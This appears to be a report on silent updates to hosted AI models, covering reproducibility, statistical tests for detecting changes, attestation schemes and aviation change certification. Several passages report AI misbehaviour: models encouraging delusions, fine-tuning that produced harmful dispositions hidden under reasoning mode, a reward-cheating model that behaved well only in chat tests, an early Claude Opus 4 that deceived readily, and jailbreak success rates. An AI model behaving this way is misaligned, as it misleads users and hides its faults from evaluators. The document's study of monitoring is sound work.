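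The evidence of change is stronger for apps and aliases. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of GPT-5 through the same API name. In August 2025, harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By early October, the ratio had reversed. A different team had run the August test, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation. According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), OpenAI can point this name at updated versions. OpenAI's 3 October update for users in distress may explain part of the improvement.

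Chatbots' answers can also drift gradually. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked how several chatbots rated presidential actions in the weeks before the US midterm elections. Over 25 days, the scores from Gemini and the Claude models moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, nearly as much as the usual gap of 0.67 to 0.88 between different models on the same day. The chatbots could search the web, so the news may have changed their answers even if the models stayed the same.

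### Research that nobody can repeat

Scientists can't check each other's results by repeating an experiment after the provider has withdrawn the model. Of the four models that Facchini audited in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later.

In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified 20,575 language research papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these papers relied on at least one version that its provider had since deprecated, and 34.3% relied on at least one that had been shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down. Only 14% of model mentions gave an exact snapshot, so for many of the others Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole model family.

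Medical research faces the same problem. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of the 50 most-used models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date came before publication or within two years after it. Of 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

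An open-weight model can still be tested after a hosted service withdraws it, but only if someone has kept a copy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested eight models through a hosted service, which withdrew four of them a month later. One of the four, Google's Gemma 3, has open weights, so another team could still run it on its own machines, though perhaps not with exactly the same results.

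Incomplete code and data, as well as withdrawn models, can prevent researchers from repeating earlier studies. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, looked at 85 software engineering papers and tried to repeat the 18 that used OpenAI models and had shared their materials. Thirteen of those had incomplete code or data. The team ran the other five and reproduced two partly and none fully. Better record-keeping would have helped more of these studies than keeping the models available for longer.

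### Does a safety test cover the next version?

Companies and outside evaluators test models for dangerous behaviour before release. Their results might no longer hold after an update, even one made for reasons unrelated to safety.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests unrelated to medicine. Training on correct advice had a much smaller effect.

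One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew. A safety test in the usual setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the damage. OpenAI changed this setting after release in GPT-5.2, and Anthropic did the same in Claude Code. Kaplan's findings are a reason to repeat safety tests after such a change, although they come from two small models that Kaplan deliberately made worse.

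Kaplan also summarises earlier experiments with similar results. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then said, among other things, that AI should enslave humanity. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked fine in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

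None of these experiments shows how often a provider's ordinary updates cause such damage. The closest real case is the April 2025 update that accidentally made GPT-4o very sycophantic.

Updates can also make a model safer, in which case older test results overstate its risk. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. During the research, Google twice replaced the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro it was serving. In some of the worst categories, such as physical violence, the last version made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones.

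Two models from one company can change in opposite directions. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 answered fewer of the sensitive questions that Chen and colleagues asked, while GPT-3.5 answered more. When they used a well-known jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the time in March and 31% in June, but GPT-3.5 still answered 96% of the time in June. An old safety result is a reasonable first guess about a new version, but it can be badly wrong in either direction.

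### Testing one version and serving another

Sometimes a published score comes from a different version of a model than the one the public receives. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers, but the score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked around 30th when LMArena added it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

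OpenAI's o3 changed between its preview and its release. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test made of visual puzzles, reported that a preview version had scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, the foundation reported that the released model was different and used less computing power. It scored 41% on low reasoning effort and 53% on medium. The December scores were valid for the preview version, which customers could not buy.

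Outside safety evaluators often have to work with unfinished models. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic published this advice in May 2025 and said it had since dealt with the main problems. Only a new test could show how much of Apollo's result still held for the released model.

Facchini proposes that every API response should identify the exact version that produced it. Testers could then at least check that they and the public are using the same version, though they couldn't detect a change to the serving stack from the version name.

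### When nothing has changed

In spring 2023, many users were convinced that OpenAI had secretly weakened GPT-4 to save money, which OpenAI denied. Chen and colleagues' study spread quickly partly because it seemed to prove these users right, although Zaharia, a co-author, confirmed that the team wasn't suggesting this.

People can believe a model has declined when it hasn't. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. Users also tend to give a model harder work once they trust it, and may compare it with newer rivals instead of with what it could do at launch.

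Chance alone would produce many complaints. Suppose a model fails at one task in ten, and each user gives it 20 tasks a week. The average user sees two failures, but about 4% see five or more. Among a million users, the model would seem more than twice as unreliable as usual to about 43,000 of them that week. Those users are the most likely to post about it, and online they find thousands of others who have noticed the same thing.

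But these explanations don't justify dismissing every complaint, as the Claude faults of 2025 and 2026 showed. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability, because it breaks prompts they worked hard on.

Willison's main criticism in 2023 was that OpenAI published so little about what it had changed. "The lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here," he said. Without release notes, users have to compare today's answers with their memory of earlier ones. Marlow can instead save the model's answers to a fixed set of old claims and run the same claims again whenever its staff suspect a change.

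## Can an outsider tell that a served model has changed?

Marlow can rerun its saved claims and compare the answers, but a model can give two different answers to the same request within a minute. An outsider has to distinguish a change to the model from this ordinary variation.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a standard problem in statistics. For any prompt, a model has some probability of giving each possible answer. These probabilities form a distribution, written here as *P* for May and *Q* for June. Outsiders see only answers drawn from *P* and *Q*. The tester assumes that *P* = *Q* and works out how often chance alone would produce two sets of answers at least as different as the ones collected. If that would happen less than, say, once in 100 tries, the tester concludes that something has changed.

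The tester also needs a reference to compare against. For an open-weight model, the published weights are enough. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6, the reference is usually the API's earlier answers, so someone has to start collecting them before the change.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation comes from sampling. A developer can remove most of that by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the highest-scoring token every time.

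The rest comes largely from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A model does a huge number of these additions for every token, and their order can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out that customers can't control how busy the server is, so the endpoint is partly random for them even at temperature zero. Successive requests may also go to different chips.

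OpenAI's older API returns a `system_fingerprint` with each response, a code for the configuration that produced it, and developers were supposed to treat a new code as a sign of a change. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending one prompt with fixed settings, from a single account, to six model names. Even the steadiest name, the pinned snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, returned 37 different codes, and the alias `gpt-4.1` returned 223.

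The codes change too often to be a useful warning that a model has changed. Nor do they show that OpenAI changed the weights of its snapshots, since they may also reflect different machines and software, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what they mean. They do contain some information. Of the 129 codes from the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, 121 also appeared under the alias `gpt-4o`, while the other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name. This fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to the August snapshot. OpenAI has since deprecated the field that returns the codes and left it out of its newer API.

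### Exams and writing samples

An outsider can check a model for changes by giving it the same test repeatedly. In 2025 a project called DailyBench did this with five models, four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Such a test also records only whether each answer is right, so a model could change the wording of every reply and keep the same score.

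Gao and colleagues compare the wording itself. They ask a model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and stop it after 50 tokens. For any two continuations of the same passage, they count the positions where the tokens match. Then they compare the average number of matches within each set with the average between the two sets:

$$D = \text{matches within } P + \text{matches within } Q - 2 \times \text{matches between } P \text{ and } Q$$

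If two May answers match in 30 places on average, two June answers also match in 30, and a May answer matches a June answer in only 22, then *D* is 30 + 30 − (2 × 22) = 16. If nothing had changed, *D* would be close to zero. In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) 77.4% of the time in the median case. It detected the mildest form of quantization much less often.

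Gao and colleagues then tried a version of the test on nine companies that were hosting Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They used Meta's published weights as the reference, and 11 of 31 endpoints differed from it. Perplexity failed on every model it hosted, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as a completely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than $1. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed anything that would alter the answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI, though the team did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.)

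Other features of the text can also reveal a change. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared properties such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, but it used 2,000 fictional reviews generated by each OpenAI model.

### Logprob tracking, step by step

The text of an answer shows only which tokens the software picked. Some APIs also return logprobs, the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities, which contain far more information. A drop in a token's probability from 60% to 55% is visible in a handful of logprobs but may take hundreds of answers to notice in text.

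Chauvin and colleagues use about the smallest request possible, the letter "x" with one token of output. Their test, called logprob tracking, works like this:

1. Send the prompt several times and save the logprobs from each response. Do the same again later.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, fill the gap with the lowest logprob in that response, since the true value can't be higher.
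3. Average each token's logprob within each batch.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all *n* tokens.

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose Marlow uses an old claim as its prompt, and sends it three times in May and three times in June.

| Token | May | Average | June | Average | Difference |
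|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.59, −0.61 | −0.60 | 0.09 |
| query | −1.21, −1.19, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.11, −1.12, −1.10 | −1.11 | 0.09 |
| investigate | −2.52, −2.55, −2.52 | −2.53 | −2.31, −2.28, −2.31 | −2.30 | 0.23 |

*S* is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.23) / 3, or about 0.14. To find out whether that is large, Marlow runs a permutation test, which pools all six responses, splits them at random into two groups of three, and recalculates *S*. If the model hasn't changed, it makes no difference which responses are labeled "May" and which "June", so a random split should often give an *S* as large as the real one. Swapping the first June response with the last May response, for example, gives only 0.05.

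There are 20 ways to split six responses into a first and a second group of three. Only two reach 0.14, the real split and the same split with the groups reversed. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, the lowest possible with three responses per batch. That isn't strong evidence, even though the table looks clear-cut. With ten per batch there are 184,756 splits, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 1 in 92,000.

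In laboratory tests on small open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. All the methods had trouble with LoRA, a parameter-efficient kind of fine-tuning. One step of LoRA changed one model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

### What four months of hourly checks found

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's. Because they had no way of knowing when a model had really changed, they used a strict threshold, flagging a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

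They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. The others included one in Grok 4 and one in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure. They found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which included the pinned snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. That snapshot later returned 129 different system codes within two months.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
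|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The OpenAI result is some of the best evidence that a provider keeps its promise about snapshots. If OpenAI's endpoints had changed as often as the average endpoint in the trial, about six changes should have been detected. A lower rate could have gone undetected, though. If each endpoint changed once every two and a half years, there would still be a 6% chance of detecting no changes.

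The rule was also much less sensitive than the laboratory tests. *S* reaches 1 only when a typical token becomes about 2.7 times more or less likely, so Marlow's example, with an *S* of 0.14, would not have counted as a change. The trial therefore shows that OpenAI made no large change that affected the first token after "x", but the rule could have missed many smaller ones.

For the open-weight models, the result is harder to interpret. One suspected change on Chutes was probably a change in how tokens are turned into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Two others appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so there were nearer 35 separate events. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

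### Prompts with two tied answers

Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that needs only the output text. The test uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

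At a temperature close to zero, even a tiny difference between the top two scores decides the answer. The table applies the earlier temperature formula to a hypothetical update that raises one token's score by 0.01.

| Prompt | Temperature | Chance of that token before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens tied | 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| Two tokens tied | 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |
| Token ahead by 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
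| Token ahead by 1 | 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

When a prompt's top two tokens are tied, a low temperature lets the update turn an even choice between them into a near certainty, which is visible in a few answers. When one token clearly leads, a low temperature hides the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change, relative to sampling noise, falls to zero for a prompt with one top token, but for a prompt with a tie it grows without limit for almost any change.

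Rounding makes some token scores exactly equal, though such ties should otherwise be almost impossible because scores can take a huge range of values. Small random variations in serving can also tip a near-tie either way. Prompts that produce these ties or near-ties, called border inputs, are easy to find. The tester sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that get more than one answer. If two tokens are tied, three tries will reveal it 75% of the time. This method found at least one border input on 102 of 131 endpoints.

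### False alarms, misses and persistence

For each border input, the tester collects 50 reference answers and later compares them with three new ones. The basic rule is to report a change if any token appears in only one of the two sets.

Suppose tokens A and B are tied and nothing has changed. The 50 reference answers will almost certainly include both. The three new answers will all be A one time in eight, and all be B one time in eight, and in either case the tester reports a change that didn't happen. The mathematical bound on false alarms gives the same result:

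$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{50} + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{3} \approx 0.25$$

If an update has broken the tie and the model now always answers A, the tester misses the change only if all 50 reference answers were also A, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. However, the same single-prompt test raises a false alarm a quarter of the time.

Reporting a change whenever any one of five prompts triggers the rule would raise the false alarm rate to 76% of checks. Chauvin and colleagues instead measure how far the new answers are from the old ones on each prompt, and average over the five. If the reference answers are evenly split, three identical new answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. If a change to the model breaks every tie, the average is 0.5. An unchanged model reaches that average only when all five prompts happen to give three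 identical answers, and the probability of that is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. In experiments, sampling five prompts ten times each also worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 is still too high for monitoring many endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, or about 1,200 checks, so they could expect roughly one false alarm. They therefore counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This excludes nearly all false alarms, but it would also miss a brief fault, such as the three days of corrupted output from Claude Opus in August 2025.

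Eight endpoints met this condition, and one case matches a public record. Together AI announced in its changelog on 29 January 2026 that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. This confirms that the method works on a real service, though the change was announced rather than silent. Two other cases involved the same DeepSeek model on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model six days before the Mistral one, so the other two hosts may have done something similar, but neither has confirmed it.

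### Accuracy against cost

Chauvin and colleagues compared the methods by making many slightly altered copies of small open-weight models and measuring how well each method distinguished the copies from the originals. The table reports AUC, the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

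| Method | What the tester needs | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Sampled text (Gao and colleagues) | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Border inputs | Text, temperature near zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The border input score comes from the later study, which used nine models instead of five, so small differences between the rows mean little. Even within the earlier study, the margins of error for the algebra questions and logprob tracking overlap a lot. The difference in cost is much clearer, although the figures somewhat overstate it. The $0.14 for logprob tracking pays for one request an hour, so a batch of ten takes ten hours to collect, while the $2.20 for border inputs pays for a complete check every hour.

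The comparison also gives tests credit for detecting changes that many customers wouldn't care about. Marlow has no reason to worry about one step of fine-tuning if every claim still goes to the same queue. The cheap tests are more useful to Marlow as a signal to rerun its 2,000 claims. They cost a few dollars a year, and only the rerun will show whether the change matters for its work.

### Newer tests

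Leshin and colleagues run a service that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours. They convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and accumulate evidence of a difference over successive checks. In trials on their own server, they detected a new model version, different inference software and quantization at the first check after the change. They needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

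In December 2025 they also detected a change at Parasail, a hosting company, in one of the few cases where a provider confirmed the cause. Parasail said it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The model itself had not changed. In November they had monitored several companies serving the same version of Kimi K2, an open-weight model. The endpoint of its developer, Moonshot, was stable throughout, while almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint registered as a change. It makes little sense to look for the date of a change in an endpoint that varies that much.

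*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. The tester asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models favour some options over others even when asked to choose at random. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source, usually the developer's official API.

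Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit. In simulations, it could also be used to identify the substitute model, if that model was on a list of candidates, and to estimate the share of requests the relay diverted to it.

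The test could also be used to look for silent changes, because it needs neither logprobs nor a temperature of zero. Someone could store Claude's answers today and compare them with the official API's answers next month. A daily check of Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $18 a year. But Miao and colleagues tested only swaps of one whole model for another, which are much easier to spot than a small update. The test can also reject a genuine model when only the settings have changed. Minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, led it to reject the genuine Claude model in up to 31% of audits. With DeepSeek Flash, moderate changes, such as asking for answers in a fixed format, led it to reject the genuine model at least 99% of the time.

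### What outsiders still can't see

None of these tests can reliably show why the answers changed. New weights, a revised system prompt and a different chip can all affect the same measurements. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change because every such change affects reproducibility. That is reasonable for researchers, but a detected change wouldn't show that a provider had broken a promise to keep the weights fixed.

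Coverage is also uneven across providers. The logprob trial included no endpoints from Anthropic or Google. The search for border inputs included a few cheap Gemini models but no Claude models, partly because Chauvin and colleagues left out expensive endpoints. Miao and colleagues tested Claude but not Gemini. All of these tests run on APIs, so they provide no evidence about changes to the apps.

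An outsider can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. In the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests still went to the right servers, so an average over a day's requests would barely have changed.

Providers are removing some of the access that testers rely on. Google (2026) deprecated temperature and two related sampling settings in the Gemini API on 21 July. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any custom value for them. A border input test would therefore still return answers, but at a temperature Google had chosen, and the tester might not realise that the test had lost most of its sensitivity. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At GPT-4.1's prices, that raises the cost of logprob tracking from $0.14 to about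 $1.70 a year, which is still affordable. Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't test two models on Amazon's service because the API hid the reasoning, including the first token.

There is no sign that either company made these changes to avoid monitoring. An easier way to avoid it would be to recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old version. A prompt like "x", sent every hour, is easy to recognise. Testers can disguise their requests as normal traffic, but Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no test of this kind can detect a change if the provider knows the prompts and has tuned the new version to match the old answers.

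### What proof from the provider would take

Publishers of downloadable software can post a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one bit changes the hash, so anyone can check their copy. A hash of a model's weights wouldn't help Marlow much, because Marlow has no copy to check. Marlow would need proof that the file with that hash produced the answer it received.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe one way to let an outsider check whether a served model has changed. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. When the model starts, the hardware records a hash of the weights and the serving configuration, and it signs every answer with a key tied to that record. An auditor could save the record on the day of a safety test and later check whether new answers are tied to the same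 record, without seeing the weights.

The auditor still has to trust that the provider set up the system honestly, and the scheme fails if the provider controls the whole signing process. Ristea and Mavroudis add that running it at commercial scale would require suitable hardware, a lot of engineering, and a key management system that doesn't yet exist for AI.

Zero-knowledge proofs would rely less on special hardware. A provider uses one to prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. According to Chauvin and colleagues, zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which they consider far too much computation for a busy service. They describe a 2025 method, TOPLOC, as requiring much less computation, but it also needs the provider's cooperation.

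*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, in which the provider shares the random seed it used for sampling. A checker with a trusted copy of the model can then repeat the random choices and should get nearly the same tokens. For a closed model, only the provider or someone it trusts with the weights could run this check.

A proof can also be too strict. A signed record of the whole serving stack would change with every software update, and customers would see the same frequent code changes that made OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` useless as an alarm. A provider could avoid this by signing the weights separately. An evaluator who had tested a model before its release could then confirm that customers were getting the same weights, even as the provider updated its servers.

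## How does aviation control a change to a certified aircraft?

Aviation inspectors can check that an aircraft matches the version that passed its tests, which outsiders can't easily do with an AI model. The regulator approves a written design by issuing a type certificate, then judges every aircraft and every later change against that design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the EU.

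### The design and the aircraft built to it

The US rules, which the government publishes online in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, define the "type design" that the regulator approves. It includes:

- the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft's configuration
- the dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes that determine its strength
- the airworthiness limitations, such as mandatory inspections and the age at which an airline must replace a part
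- any other data an inspector would need to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison

The European list, which Britain has kept in UK CAA's *21.A.31 Type design*, is nearly identical.

According to CustomsMobile's *Type certificate*, a copy of the relevant US rule, the certificate includes the design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, and the regulations that the FAA checked the design against. Anyone can therefore find out which edition of the safety rules an aircraft had to meet.

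To get a certificate, a manufacturer submits the design, test reports and calculations, and the FAA can carry out any inspection or flight test it needs. Before the FAA's test, the manufacturer has to show that the test aircraft matches the design. It then may not change the aircraft without permission before handing it over, so it can't easily have one version tested and sell another.

Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. An aircraft can fall short of this even if its design is good. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that the approved design required to hold the panel in place.

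Even after selling an aircraft, the manufacturer generally has to tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a defect has caused one of a list of serious problems, such as a fire or interference with normal control of the aircraft.

### Minor and major changes

Section 21.93 of the US rules, in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, classifies a change as minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, so a manufacturer who can't show that a change is minor has to treat it as major.

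According to the FAA, the company that holds the type certificate classifies each change as minor or major itself. It can also approve its own minor changes, using a method the FAA has accepted, before it sends the agency any data. For a major change, it must give the FAA the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and sign a statement that they do. Similarly, in Europe, an approved design organisation can normally classify its own changes and approve the minor ones, while EASA approves most of the major ones.

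However, the FAA doesn't check every item in a major change itself. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make many of the findings on its behalf. This saves the agency from hiring thousands of specialists, but the employees who make these findings work for the company that wants the approval.

People can also disagree about what counts as "appreciable". AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010) reported that when the FAA drafted new guidance on where to draw the line, a trade association for makers of replacement parts complained that the draft "appeared to introduce more uncertainty".

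A company that wants to make a major change to an aircraft it didn't design applies for a supplemental type certificate, which approves that one change. The original manufacturer can choose between a supplemental certificate and an amendment to its own certificate. The table gives typical examples.

| Change | Class | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| A cabin reading light replaced by a similar one | Minor | The manufacturer, by a method the FAA accepts |
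| A satellite antenna fitted to the roof by an outside company | Major | Supplemental type certificate from the FAA |
| New engines on an existing airliner | Major | Usually an amended type certificate from the FAA |
| A redesign so extensive that nearly everything needs checking again | Beyond a change to the old certificate | New type certificate |

### When an old design has to meet new rules

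Safety rules get stricter over time, so a manufacturer can save a lot of work by changing an old design instead of starting a new one. Section 21.101 limits this by requiring, by default, that a change and the areas it affects meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer can use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", if the change doesn't affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety.

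Not every major change is significant. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider the change together with relevant earlier ones, which makes it harder to turn an old aircraft into a new one through a series of small steps. The FAA's guidance, *AC 21.101-1B* (2022), has a separate section on these cumulative effects.

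The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) explains that the agency adopted this approach because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. The Boeing 737, for example, received its type certificate in 1967, and Boeing was still amending it fifty years later.

The FAA usually estimates that approval takes five to nine years for a new aircraft type and three to five years for an amended type certificate. Boeing's 787, a new design, took about eight years from application to approval in 2011. The 737 MAX, an amendment, took about five years, from January 2012 to March 2017. Smaller changes that still count as major can take months, and a manufacturer can approve a minor change as soon as it completes its own checks.

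### Changing one word of flight software

Software that affects an aircraft's safety is part of its approved design. Manufacturers normally develop it under DO-178C, a standard that industry bodies in the US and Europe published in 2011. Regulators accept the standard as a way to show that software complies with the law, although it is not itself a law.

The amount of work DO-178C requires depends on the software's level, which reflects the worst thing that could happen if the software went wrong. The standard sets a number of objectives for each level, such as reviewing the requirements or testing the finished code.

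| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision tested both ways |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement run at least once |
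| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | No such requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No such requirement |

Suppose a level A program may move a control surface only if the autopilot is on and at least one of two sensors is working. The autopilot and the two sensors can be in eight combinations of states, but four tests are enough to show that each of the three affects whether the program may move the surface.

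| Autopilot on | Sensor 1 working | Sensor 2 working | Movement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

From the top row, either switching off the autopilot or losing sensor 1 changes the result. With sensor 1 out, restoring sensor 2 allows the movement again. For a decision with ten conditions, a tester may need as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

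Now suppose the manufacturer wants the program to require both sensors. In the code, this could mean changing a single "or" to "and". The engineers would go through roughly these steps:

1. They record the reason for the change and update the written requirement, since the code has to follow from a requirement.
2. They go back to the safety assessment. The program is now less likely to act on false information, but it will stop working whenever either sensor fails. If losing the function is dangerous, the change may have created a new hazard.
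3. They carry out a change impact analysis, tracing the change from the requirement through the design and code to the tests. They also look for other parts of the program that use the same data, and check that everything still fits within the computer's memory and time limits.
4. They change the code, review it, and test both the changed part and everything the analysis identified as affected. Two of the four tests above now have a different correct answer, and the set needs a new case in which both sensors work.
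5. They give the new version its own part number and record exactly which source files, compiler and settings produced it.
6. The manufacturer classifies the change as minor or major and gets the corresponding approval. Airlines can then install it.

Retesting depends on the impact analysis. If engineers overlook a connection between two functions during that analysis, they may test the changed function thoroughly and never notice the effect on the other. Under DO-178C, engineers check software against its requirements, so a program can pass every test and still be dangerous if a requirement is flawed.

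### Which aircraft has which version?

Mechanics could once identify a flight computer's version from its label. In 2009 Airbus began introducing A320 flight-control and autopilot computers that can take new software without being removed from the aircraft, so two computers with the same hardware number may now contain different programs. Airbus' *A320 Family Aircraft configuration* warns that loading the wrong version puts the aircraft in an uncertified configuration, just as fitting the wrong physical part would.

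Pilots may not notice that an aircraft is running an older program. On A320s with tall wingtips, called sharklets, the software reduces the load on the wings. An older program lacks this function, so the wings may suffer fatigue that nobody has studied. Another older program lacks an improvement meant to prevent hard landings, so a crew could be relying on protection they don't have.

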